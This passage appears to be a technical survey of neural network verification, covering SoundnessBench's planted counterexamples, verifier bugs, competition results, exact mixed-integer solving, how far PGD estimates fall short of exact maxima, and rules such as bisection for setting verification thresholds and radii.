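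Zhou and colleagues then attacked every planted input with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million gradient steps per input. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. They missed at least seven of the ten in 22 of the 26 networks, but found all ten in one network with average pooling.

The survivors lie extremely close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Zhou and colleagues used PGD on two of the networks to look for the nearest correctly classified point. The mean distance was 0.00026 for an average-pooling network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, and 0.00073 for a vision transformer with 75 inputs and a radius of 0.2. The distances are small because the training method gives the wrong class only a slight lead at the planted point, while adversarial training keeps correcting the points around it.

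A cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the box for the average-pooling network. Trying all 33.5 million corners would probably fail as well, because the corner nearest to a planted point is typically more than 0.009 away, over 30 times the distance to the decision boundary. These figures are rough, since the region may extend further in some directions.

### Errors in verifiers

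Four verifiers then tried to prove the false properties, with 100 seconds for each. Three of them produced false proofs. The table gives two figures each for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, one for the version that splits the problem by the state of the hidden units and one for the version that splits it by ranges of the input.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
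|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The average-pooling errors all came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use to compute bounds. It assumed that neighbouring pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps, and it returned wrong bounds without a warning on networks where they did. Its developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, though its developers suspected the connection to an external solver. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but neither supported the transformers.

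A verifier can pass this test and still contain serious errors. When Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT discard a random share of their subproblems, the first false proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%. A damaged verifier still has to finish its false proof within the time limit, which may explain why smaller errors went unnoticed.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

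The annual verification competition adopted new versions of SoundnessBench in 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 version every property was false, so any claimed proof was probably an error. That version dropped a safeguard of the original design, which included regular inputs so that a developer couldn't pass by never answering "proved". Kaulen and colleagues list no incorrect results for α,β-CROWN on any regular benchmark that year, including SoundnessBench. Across all the regular benchmarks, NeuralSAT had five incorrect results, CORA two and SobolBox 55 under the stricter way of checking counterexamples. SobolBox can answer "proved" from its samples alone, so such errors are to be expected.

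The 2026 version had 60 properties on two networks, some true and some false.

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

There were at least 45 counterexamples, and SuperSimple's PGD search found none of them. By 2026, the best verifiers could find them. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both use branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller parts, but the totals don't show whether this or a stronger attack led them to the counterexamples.

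This was α,β-CROWN's only penalty on the regular benchmarks in 2026, and without it the verifier would have placed first on this one. Ladner and colleagues count such penalties under "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", which covers both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample (CE). The penalty alone therefore doesn't show that α,β-CROWN proved a false property, and the same is true of NeuralSAT's eight penalties.

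### Do ordinary networks contain such regions?

SoundnessBench proves that a network can contain counterexamples that five million gradient steps miss. It doesn't show how often this happens when no one plants them deliberately, and some of its results suggest that it is uncommon. Ordinary adversarial training left no hidden counterexamples at the planted points, and even the full method failed at 54 of 260 points. The networks are also unusual because they memorised random labels for a few inputs over 5,000 passes through the data.

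The attacks found no counterexample near any of the 260 regular inputs. On the networks with a single convolutional layer, NeuralSAT proved up to 47.5% of the regular properties, so in those cases there was no counterexample to find. The rest are undecided, and some could contain narrow regions of counterexamples that nobody planted.

Training a network on PGD examples also gives a reason to expect some hidden counterexamples, because it removes the ones that PGD finds and puts no direct pressure on the ones it misses. A tester who then evaluates the network with a similar search will overestimate its robustness. Ordinary adversarial training may rarely create narrow regions of counterexamples, but a PGD search is unlikely to find any that exist. Measuring how much PGD misses in practice requires comparing its estimates with exact maxima on ordinary networks.

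Planted counterexamples can also test the search. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) used them to identify weak attacks, so its counterexamples did not need to be hidden from strong ones. If a search misses a counterexample that a competent attack should find, its estimate is not a sound basis for a threshold. Finding one shows only that the search works on counterexamples of that difficulty.

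## How far PGD estimates fall short of exact maxima

For a small enough ReLU network, a solver can compute the maximum f* exactly, and subtracting the PGD estimate m from it gives the shortfall. Published results vary widely. PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the images that had counterexamples on four classifiers of handwritten digits, but none on one classifier of colour photographs.

### A network as a mixed-integer program

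Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either active or inactive, and together these states determine which linear function the network applies to an input. Choosing the states is the hard part of finding the overall maximum, because once they are fixed, f is linear and a linear program can find its maximum over the inputs that produce them.

Tjeng and colleagues leave that choice to the solver. Take a unit y = ReLU(z), and suppose z can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The unit gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

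y ≥ z

y ≥ 0

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a = 1, the first and fourth constraints leave only y = z. If a = 0, the second and third leave only y = 0. The remaining constraints force z ≥ 0 in the first case and z ≤ 0 in the second, so the description is exact. Together with the linear layers and the limits on the input, these constraints form a mixed-integer linear program. Solving it gives f* and an input that attains it.

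The running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, has two units and therefore four combinations:

| a₁ | a₂ | Inputs that fit | Largest f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | none | – |

PGD from a start at 0.3 never leaves the first row. The solver compares all four and returns 1.5.

A solver rarely has to try every combination. It first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is at least f*. For a single ReLU, this relaxation allows every point in the triangle between the kinked line and the line y = u(z − l)/(u − l). In the running example, the relaxed maximum is 1.5, at x = −1. Since f(−1) is also 1.5, the solver can stop without fixing any unit.

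In deeper networks the relaxed maximum is usually too high. The solver then picks a unit, solves one program with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and continues splitting. This method, called branch and bound, drops a branch as soon as its relaxed maximum is no higher than a value of f that some real input has already reached. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. After two splits, the search finds an input with a value of 9. One remaining branch has a relaxed maximum of 7, and the other contains no valid input, so 9 is the exact maximum.

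### Why exact solving stops scaling

If n units can be in either state, the solver may have to check 2ⁿ combinations. A unit needs no binary variable if z keeps the same sign over the whole allowed set, and the solving time depends mostly on how many units still need one. The table gives averages per image for Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers at a radius of 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Time |
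|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Certified bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer | A different certified bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

"Certified bound" means training minimised a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss. The solver took longest on the smallest network, where it reached its 1,200-second limit on 16% of the images.

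The values of l and u also affect the running time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with a range from −M to M, the mean time for the first network rose from 3.5 seconds to about 77 minutes. Their program therefore computes rough ranges quickly and refines one only if the unit's state is still undecided.

Normally trained networks are much harder for the solver. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, ran the same solver on a normally trained digit classifier with only 200 hidden units. At a radius of 0.05, with an hour per image, they could establish only that the robust error was between 53.37% and 94.04%. Robust error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies, or that some allowed perturbation makes it misclassify.

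Exact answers therefore come mostly from networks whose training made them easy to verify. PGD may do better or worse on other networks, and we can't tell which from the comparisons below.

### Counterexamples that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact robust errors for four small convolutional networks trained with a certified bound. The last column shows the share of breakable images that PGD missed. An image is breakable if the network classifies it correctly but a counterexample exists.

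| Radius | Error on unaltered images | Robust error, PGD | Robust error, exact | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD misses a much larger share of the errors once the error on unaltered images is subtracted. In the first row, PGD's estimate is 4.11% and the exact maximum is 4.38%. The network misclassified 189 of the 10,000 test images before any perturbation. That leaves 249 breakable images, of which PGD broke 222 and missed 27. In the last row, it missed 976 of 2,285.

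Each row is a different network, trained for its own radius, so the table doesn't show how PGD gets worse on one network as the radius grows. Other factors also affect the miss rate. At radius 0.3, PGD missed 34% of the breakable images on the large convolutional network and 21% on the small one. Salman and colleagues solved four fully connected networks exactly at the same four radii. On those networks, PGD missed 10%, 12%, 12% and 9%, with no steady rise.

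The strength of the attack is also unknown, because Tjeng and colleagues do not give the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts used to get these figures. A search with many restarts and a better objective would probably have missed fewer images, so the 43% figure does not apply to PGD in general.

In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues examine which images PGD misses. They grouped the images by the exact distance to their nearest counterexample, in bins 0.01 wide, and ran PGD once per image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest counterexample was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. At the same distance, it succeeded less often on networks trained for larger radii.

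Tjeng and colleagues' explanation is that fewer starting points lead to a counterexample when the nearest one is far from the original input. If the nearest counterexample is at distance 0.1 and the radius is 0.4, counterexamples probably fill much of the ball, and many starting points lead to one. If the nearest is at 0.39, counterexamples occupy a thin part of the ball near its edge. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many counterexamples as possible just inside the radius. Zhou and colleagues later did something similar in SoundnessBench.

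These percentages are a poor guide to how much slack a threshold needs. Suppose an image's nearest counterexample is at distance 0.395, the radius is 0.4, and the largest logit margin rises by 10 per unit of radius. The true maximum margin is only about 0.05, so a search that misses the counterexample and reaches −0.01 is 0.06 too low. The percentages alone can't rule out large shortfalls either.

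### Distance to the nearest counterexample

Exact methods can also measure how much an attack overestimates the safe radius. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this for a digit classifier with three layers of 24 hidden units, using ten images and all nine wrong labels for each. The attack was the Carlini–Wagner method, which uses gradients to minimise the distance to the original image plus a penalty for not yet reaching the wrong label. Like PGD, it is a local gradient search and can get stuck for the same reasons.

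An exact verifier called Reluplex then looked for closer counterexamples by binary search, to a precision of 0.001. The table covers the L∞ cases in which Reluplex finished.

| Network | Cases finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

The distance found by the attack was on average within 12% of the exact distance on both networks, but in many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact counterexamples were between 21% and 47% closer to the image than the attack's, depending on the target label.

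Carlini and colleagues looked at the worst cases and found that the gradient at first led away from the nearest counterexample, so the search ended at a worse local minimum. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the exact answer, the same search converged to it. Random steps before the search did not help much, as we would expect in 784 dimensions, where a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one.

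When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others too. The average shortfall over a test set can therefore hide a few images with large shortfalls.

The shortfall hardly affected the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training increased the exact distance by a factor of 4.2, compared with 4.3 by the attack's estimates.

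### Weak searches and loose bounds

Most of the gap between a PGD estimate and a certified upper bound may come from the verifier. Salman and colleagues measured this with two kinds of relaxation. The fast one solves the relaxed problem approximately. The tight one gives the best bound that any method can achieve by replacing each ReLU separately with a triangle. Computing it took most of the experiment's processor time, which totaled more than 22 years. The table shows robust errors for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

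| Training | Radius | PGD | Exact solver | Tight relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

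In the second row, the PGD and fast relaxation figures differ by 9.2 points. The true robust error is at most 5.78%, so PGD accounts for at most 1.6 of those points and the relaxation for at least 7.6. Running PGD with more restarts would therefore leave most of the gap in place.

The last row shows the opposite case. Only 2.9 points separate PGD from the tight relaxation, and PGD's shortfall accounts for 2.6 of them. As the verifier improves, a larger share of the remaining gap comes from the search.

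Two years later, Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN, a verifier that combines fast bounds with branch and bound, on an adversarially trained digit classifier at a radius of 0.3. After 200 steps of PGD, 76.5% of 200 images had no known counterexample. An earlier verifier based on semidefinite programming, a tighter but much slower kind of relaxation, had proved 43.4% of the images robust, while β-CROWN proved 70.5%. The gap between the PGD estimate and the proven share shrank from 33 points to 6 with the same attack, so the older verifier accounted for at least 27 of the original 33 points.

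On a few networks, proofs show that PGD missed few or no breakable images. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, β-CROWN proved 24.8% of 1,000 images robust, and PGD broke all the others that the network classified correctly, so it missed no breakable images. For a small convolutional digit classifier, β-CROWN proved 72.7% of images robust, and 73.2% were still classified correctly after PGD, so PGD missed at most five images in 1,000.

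Wang and colleagues also plotted the PGD value of the margin against its certified bound for 100 random images on each of two networks. (They minimise the correct class's lead, so PGD gives the upper bound.) β-CROWN's bounds were closer to the PGD values than the semidefinite bounds were on every image, and took 3 minutes per image instead of 178. The difference between the PGD value and the certified bound is the most by which PGD can have missed the exact minimum for an image. A tester needs this difference to choose a threshold, and a table of robust errors, which only counts images, doesn't include it.

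### Branch and bound as an attack

An exact solver also works as an attack, because every input it examines gives a valid lower bound on f*. It searches over the states of hidden units instead of following the gradient from one input to the next, so it doesn't get stuck at local maxima. On every network Tjeng and colleagues tested, the solver found a counterexample for each image where PGD had found one, and for others as well.

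The solver can find adversarial inputs that PGD misses even when it can't finish the proof. On the 500-unit network in the table of solving times, it ran out of time for about one image in six but still raised the proven robust error from PGD's 11.51% to 14.36%, an increase of 285 images.

This advantage depends on the solver. For the small convolutional network at radius 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two open-source solvers:

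| Method | Robust error found |
|---|---|
| Gurobi (commercial solver) | 4.38% |
| Cbc (open source) | 4.30% |
| PGD | 4.11% |
| GLPK (open source) | 3.50% |

GLPK, with the same formulation and time limit, was a worse attack than PGD. The commercial solver does not always improve on PGD either. On Salman and colleagues' normally trained network at a radius of 0.05, PGD and the solver each found counterexamples that put robust error at 53.37%, even though the solver had an hour per image.

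*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a branch-and-bound search designed for attacks. The search computes fast bounds on graphics processors to find the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. It also collects promising inputs from attacks that take little compute, then searches unit states similar to those the inputs produce. It found counterexamples where attacks that search the input space had failed. Because it follows only the most promising branches, its failure to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

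PGD can help an exact solver. If PGD has found an input with f = 4.1, the solver can drop every branch whose relaxed maximum is 4.1 or less. The solver can also run a few PGD steps from the input that a relaxed program returns, which may raise the best known value and eliminate more branches. Carlini and colleagues used their attack in a similar way. Because each call to Reluplex was slow, they started the binary search from the attack's counterexample to reduce the number of calls.

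### Largest outputs of control networks

Setting a limit on an output requires its exact maximum, and fewer studies have measured how close PGD comes to it. Strong and colleagues compared exact maxima with estimates from three gradient methods on two groups of aircraft networks. The first group was the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden units. The second was a set of small networks that use a 128-pixel image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line.

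The three methods were the single-step fast gradient sign method, PGD and L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. L-BFGS came closest to the exact maxima. Many of the gradient methods' values were close to the maxima, but some fell well short. Strong and colleagues present the results as a scatter plot and give no average shortfall.

L-BFGS took a median of 0.35 seconds per problem and PGD 0.19. A tester with a few inputs and a smooth objective can easily afford to run both and keep the higher value. (One fault in the L-BFGS program made a few runs last over an hour, so a time limit is sensible.)

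Exact solving was much less reliable. With two hours per problem, the best solver finished all 180 runway problems but only 97 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. The plot leaves out problems that no solver finished, and the gradient methods may have done worse on those.

### Power-grid networks

Power-grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce. A neural network can approximate the solution much faster, but its answer may violate the limits of a generator or transmission line. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used a mixed-integer program to find the largest such violation when each load can vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

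They compared it with the largest violation among 100,000 sampled inputs. The table gives some results for generator limits, averaged over five trained networks per grid.

| Loads in the grid | Largest in the samples | Exact worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.1 |
| 21 | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW | 5.2 |
| 99 | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 6.7 |
| 199 | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 7.7 |

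For transmission lines in the grid with 99 loads, the ratio was 32.7. Across all the grids and both kinds of limit, the ratio averaged 6.7.

These ratios measure how far random sampling fell short. They don't directly measure PGD's shortfall, because Venzke and colleagues did not run PGD. There is some reason to expect PGD to do better. The worst inputs lay on the boundary of the allowed set, which sign steps with clipping reach quickly. A random sample of 99 loads almost never has most of them near their limits at once.

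The true worst case could be even higher than the reported exact value. To make the programs smaller, Venzke and colleagues fixed every hidden unit that had the same state on all the sampled inputs, which was more than half of the units. An input outside the samples could switch one of these units, and the program would exclude that input.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers can now handle larger power-grid networks, but the newer results still don't isolate PGD's shortfall. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) studied grids with up to 793 buses (connection points) and used more realistic physics that multiplies voltages by currents. These products make the mixed-integer program too hard to solve at that size, so the paper used α,β-CROWN with a binary search for a limit on the size of the violation. The search lowers the limit when the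 verifier proves it and raises it when the verifier finds a counterexample.

If the verifier runs out of time, the search also moves to a higher threshold, even without a counterexample. The final threshold is still a valid upper bound, but it may be well above the true maximum. Giraud and colleagues report bounds larger than the largest violations among 5,000 test inputs. This gap reflects both sampling's failure to find the worst inputs and the looseness of the verifier's bounds. Running PGD would show how much of the gap a better search could close.

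Competition benchmarks with a known number of counterexamples provide more direct evidence. In the 2026 results described earlier, the simple verifier that begins with PGD found every counterexample on the sentence classifiers but missed about a third on the logic puzzles. PGD's shortfall therefore still depends heavily on the network.

The most relevant shortfall is the one measured on the network in question. A tester can shrink the allowed set until a complete verifier can finish, find f* there by binary search, and compare it with the PGD estimate for the same set. If the full set has a radius of 0.1 and the verifier can finish at 0.03, repeating the comparison at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 shows whether the shortfall grows with the radius. But a small shortfall at 0.03 doesn't guarantee a small one at 0.1, because the larger set may contain peaks that the smaller one doesn't.

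## Setting a verification threshold from a PGD estimate

A verifier needs a specific claim to prove, such as "f(x) never exceeds τ on the allowed set". The PGD estimate m and a certified upper bound u divide the possible thresholds into three ranges. If τ is below m, the claim is false, and the input where PGD reached m is a counterexample. If τ is at or above u, the claim is true, and the calculation of u proves it. The verifier is needed only if τ is at least m and below u.

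In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, an unlucky search gives m = 1. Interval arithmetic, which adds the largest possible values of the two terms, gives u = 2.5.

| Threshold | Status before verification | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Refuted by f(1) = 1 | No |
| 1.1 | Undecided | No |
| 1.6 | Undecided | Yes |
| 2.5 | Proved by interval arithmetic | Yes |

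The claim changes from false to true at f* = 1.5, which is inside the undecided zone, but the tester doesn't know this value. The zone narrows when a better search raises its lower end or a better verifier lowers its upper end.

### Thresholds fixed by a requirement

The application often fixes the threshold. For example, a classifier's logit margin must stay below zero, or a motor may tolerate an input of at most 1.2 volts. The tester can then use PGD as a quick check before running the verifier. If m exceeds the limit, the claim is false and the verifier isn't needed. If m is below the limit, as in the unlucky search with a limit of 1.2, the claim may still be false, and only the verifier can determine whether it holds.

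If a network breaks a fixed limit, an engineer can retrain it, restrict its inputs, or ask whoever set the limit whether it can change. Raising τ to 1.6 would produce a provable claim, but the motor could still burn out.

Other thresholds are free, meaning that any provable value is useful and a lower one is more useful. For example, a designer who replaces a neural controller with simple linear formulas may need to know how far the two can differ. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark like this, where a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway and its output must stay within a margin of the linear formula's. PGD can help choose this margin.

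### Slack, percentages and points in between

The simplest rule for a free threshold is τ = m + s, where s is a fixed slack in the units of the output. The slack has to cover the search's shortfall and leave enough margin for the verifier to finish. A tester can base s on the shortfall measured on a smaller allowed set. If m + s exceeds u, the tester should use u, which is already proved.

With s = 0.1, the unlucky search gives τ = 1.1, which is a false bound. The failed attempt is still useful, because any counterexample lies to the left of x = −0.867. One PGD step of 0.25 from that counterexample reaches x = −1 and raises m to 1.5. The same slack then gives τ = 1.6, which is a true bound.

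A percentage needs no units, but the slack it gives depends on where the output's zero is. Adding 10% gives a slack of 2 for an estimate of 20, but only 0.0001 for an estimate of 0.001. The rule fails for negative estimates. If the largest margin PGD finds is −2, multiplying by 1.1 gives a threshold of −2.2, which that margin already exceeds. Using 10% of the absolute value avoids this but is still arbitrary. A maximum temperature of 20 °C would get a slack of 2 degrees, but the same temperature written as 293 kelvin would get a slack of 29.

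A tester who wants a relative slack can take a percentage of m − f(c), the amount by which PGD raised the output above its value at the centre. Adding a constant to the output doesn't change this difference. The slack can still be too small if PGD barely raised the output.

A third rule places τ at a chosen fraction of the way from m to u. In the running example, halfway is 1.75, which makes the claim to be verified true, and a quarter of the way is 1.375, which makes it false. Under this rule, a loose verifier produces a loose threshold. If u were 100, the halfway point would be 50.5, which would probably be easy to prove but of little use.

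If one threshold has to hold around many inputs, the tester should start from the largest of their PGD estimates. The threshold will then be much looser than necessary for most inputs, and the verifier will spend most of its time on the few with the highest estimates.

### Bisection on the threshold

Bisection corrects a bad first guess automatically. The tester keeps two numbers, the highest value known to be too low and the lowest value known to be provable, and asks the verifier about the midpoint. A proof lowers the upper number to the midpoint, and a counterexample raises the lower number. Each answer halves the interval, so reaching a tolerance t takes

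log₂((u − m) / t)

calls, rounded up. From 1 to 2.5 with a tolerance of 0.01, this is log₂(150) = 7.2, so eight calls.

| Call | τ | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | Proved | 1 to 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.375 | Counterexample | 1.375 to 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.5625 | Proved | 1.375 to 1.5625 |
| 4 | 1.4688 | Counterexample | 1.4688 to 1.5625 |
| 5 | 1.5156 | Proved | 1.4688 to 1.5156 |
| 6 | 1.4922 | Counterexample | 1.4922 to 1.5156 |
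| 7 | 1.5039 | Proved | 1.4922 to 1.5039 |
| 8 | 1.4980 | Counterexample | 1.4980 to 1.5039 |

The tester can report τ = 1.504, rounded up so that the proof still covers it. This is within 0.004 of the true maximum, even though the initial PGD estimate was a third too low.

The next table compares the four rules when the search is unlucky and when it finds the true maximum. In both cases u is 2.5.

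| Rule | τ if m = 1 | τ if m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 | 1.1, false | 1.6, true |
| Add 10% | 1.1, false | 1.65, true |
| Halfway to u | 1.75, true | 2.0, true |
| Bisect to 0.01 | 1.504, true, 8 calls | 1.508, true, 7 calls |

With bisection, the unlucky search adds only one verifier call. A poor upper bound adds more, since starting from u = 100 would take 14 calls. Neither error makes the final threshold false. The effort put into PGD therefore matters most when the tester can make only one or two verifier calls.

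The tester can usually do better than plain bisection. The value of f at the counterexample from the second call may be well above 1.375, and running PGD from that point raises the lower bound to 1.5. Testing τ = 1.51 next would finish the search in three calls. Some verifiers also report the bound they reached, which may be below the τ they were given. If the verifier proves f ≤ 1.75 by splitting the interval at zero, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1.5 on the left half and 1 on the right, so that one call has already proved f ≤ 1.5.

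If the search was good, starting at m plus the tolerance replaces bisection with a single proof. However, a threshold just above the true maximum f* is usually the hardest to prove, and on a large network the verifier may run out of time. The early steps of bisection are easier because their thresholds are usually further from f*.

After a time-out, the tester should leave both numbers unchanged and try a higher threshold. The final answer then includes both numbers, such as "proved at 1.6, refuted at 1.5, undecided in between".

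### Bisection on the radius

If the threshold is fixed, the tester can bisect on the radius ε instead. PGD now gives the upper end of the interval, and the verifier gives the lower end.

In the running example with τ = 0.9, the one-sided search and the loose verifier narrowed the critical radius, which is 0.8, to between 0.6 and 0.9. Bisecting this interval with a complete verifier locates the radius to within 0.01 in five calls. The verifier proves the claim at 0.75, refutes it at 0.825, proves it at 0.7875, refutes it at 0.80625 and proves it at 0.796875. A safe radius has to be rounded down, so the tester can report 0.796.

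The distance to a counterexample often gives a better upper limit than the radius at which the verifier searched. If the call at 0.825 returns x = −0.81, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.81. The same applies to counterexamples found by PGD. One PGD run may succeed at a radius of 0.10 and a later run may fail at 0.11, although the larger ball contains the same counterexample. The tester should keep the smallest distance at which any run has found a counterexample and ignore later failures at larger radii.

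Bisecting on the radius generally takes more computation than bisecting on the threshold, because each new radius changes the allowed set and the verifier has to compute new bounds. When the allowed set is fixed, one bound u is enough to verify every threshold at or above u.

### Critical radii across a test set

Repeating this search for many inputs produces a distribution of critical radii. Bosman, Berger and colleagues published such distributions for twelve ordinarily trained classifiers of handwritten digits in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025). They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those that each network classified correctly, which gave 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair, they searched over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with a one-hour limit on each verifier call.

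Ordinary binary search over 200 values should take at most eight verifier calls. In practice it averaged 12.7 on the training images and once took 74, because a call that runs out of time or memory doesn't show which half to search next. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran several radii in parallel. The verifier can stop the run at a smaller radius once it proves a larger one safe, or the run at a larger radius once it finds a counterexample at a smaller one. Running two radii at a time reduced the average to 11.8 calls and the mean time per image from 9,781 seconds to 6,717, but increased total processor time by a quarter.

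For 61 of the 2,301 pairs, failed calls left the largest proved radius and the smallest refuted radius more than one grid step apart. Bosman and colleagues used the largest proved radius for these pairs, which is the safe choice. A PGD search before each call could have saved some of the verification work, since refuting a radius takes only a counterexample.

For eleven of the twelve networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. With about 100 images per sample, the statistical test used can miss moderate departures from this shape. If the pattern holds, it affects the choice of a single radius for a whole test set. Suppose the median critical radius is 0.020 and the natural logarithm of the radii has a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is then about 0.023, but a radius that is safe for 95% of the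 images is only 0.0088. The mean therefore overstates how safe a typical image is, and overstates the safety of the most fragile images much more.

A full distribution also shows the share of images that are robust at each radius, whereas robust accuracy gives that share at only one radius chosen in advance. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Most adversarially trained networks did not follow the log-normal pattern, so a tester shouldn't assume that a new network does without checking. For some networks that classify colour photographs or traffic signs, verification took too much computation to locate the critical radii precisely.

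### Time-outs near the critical radius

*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that time-outs were concentrated near the radius where answers change from proved to refuted. The experiment used three small digit classifiers and ten images. It began with 20 widely spaced radii per image, then approached the change from both sides in steps of 0.002 until the solver reached its one-hour limit.

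| Network | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 144 |
| mnist-net, 256×2 | 118 | 26 | 138 |
| mnist-net, 256×4 | 63 | 0 | 192 |

Time-outs make up 59% of all runs, partly because the design deliberately added radii in the difficult region. The solver is also general-purpose and does not run an attack first. It timed out at most of the radii where a counterexample probably existed, and a PGD search might have settled many of these cases in seconds. PGD can't prove that no counterexample exists, so when a proof times out, the tester has to allow more time or accept a smaller radius.

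Bosman and colleagues mainly investigated whether a solver can reuse its work from one problem on the next, which is called warm-starting. The reused work includes the tree of cases the solver has already split. When the solver went from one provable radius to a larger provable one, its average time fell by 89% to 97%, depending on the network. Warm-starting from a nearby radius also solved 191 problems that had previously timed out, 170 of them from a proved radius. Including starts from other images and other networks, they report a total of 300 out of 474, although the entries in their results table add up to 255.

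When the solver instead moved from a larger refuted radius to a smaller one, reusing work raised the average time from 142 to 731 seconds. This suggests using PGD to approach the critical radius from above and a warm-started solver to approach it from below. The solver in the study, SYMPHONY, is not among the fastest for this task, so the savings may be smaller in a leading verifier.

A tester who sets the slack as small as 0.001 will spend most of the verifier's time near the critical value, where calls are most likely to end without an answer. It makes sense to start with a larger slack and reduce it only if the difference would affect a decision.

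### How competition benchmarks use PGD

Like testers with a free threshold, designers of verification benchmarks choose where to set it, but they want problems hard enough to separate good verifiers from weak ones. They therefore choose radii and thresholds in the undecided zone.

The OVAL21 benchmark, part of the 2022 competition, gave each image its own radius. Its designers used binary search to find two radii for each image: the largest at which a gradient attack failed, and the smallest at which a fast relaxation failed to prove robustness. They set the image's radius two thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger. For example, if the relaxation first fails at 2/255 and the attack first succeeds just above 5/255, the radius is 4/255.

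Another benchmark from that year, SRI ResNet, set its radius to at most 0.7 times the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. At the 0.7 limit, the property is true only if the attack's radius is less than about 1.43 times the critical one. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues described earlier, the exact distance was sometimes 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. An error of that size would make a property at the 0.7 limit false.

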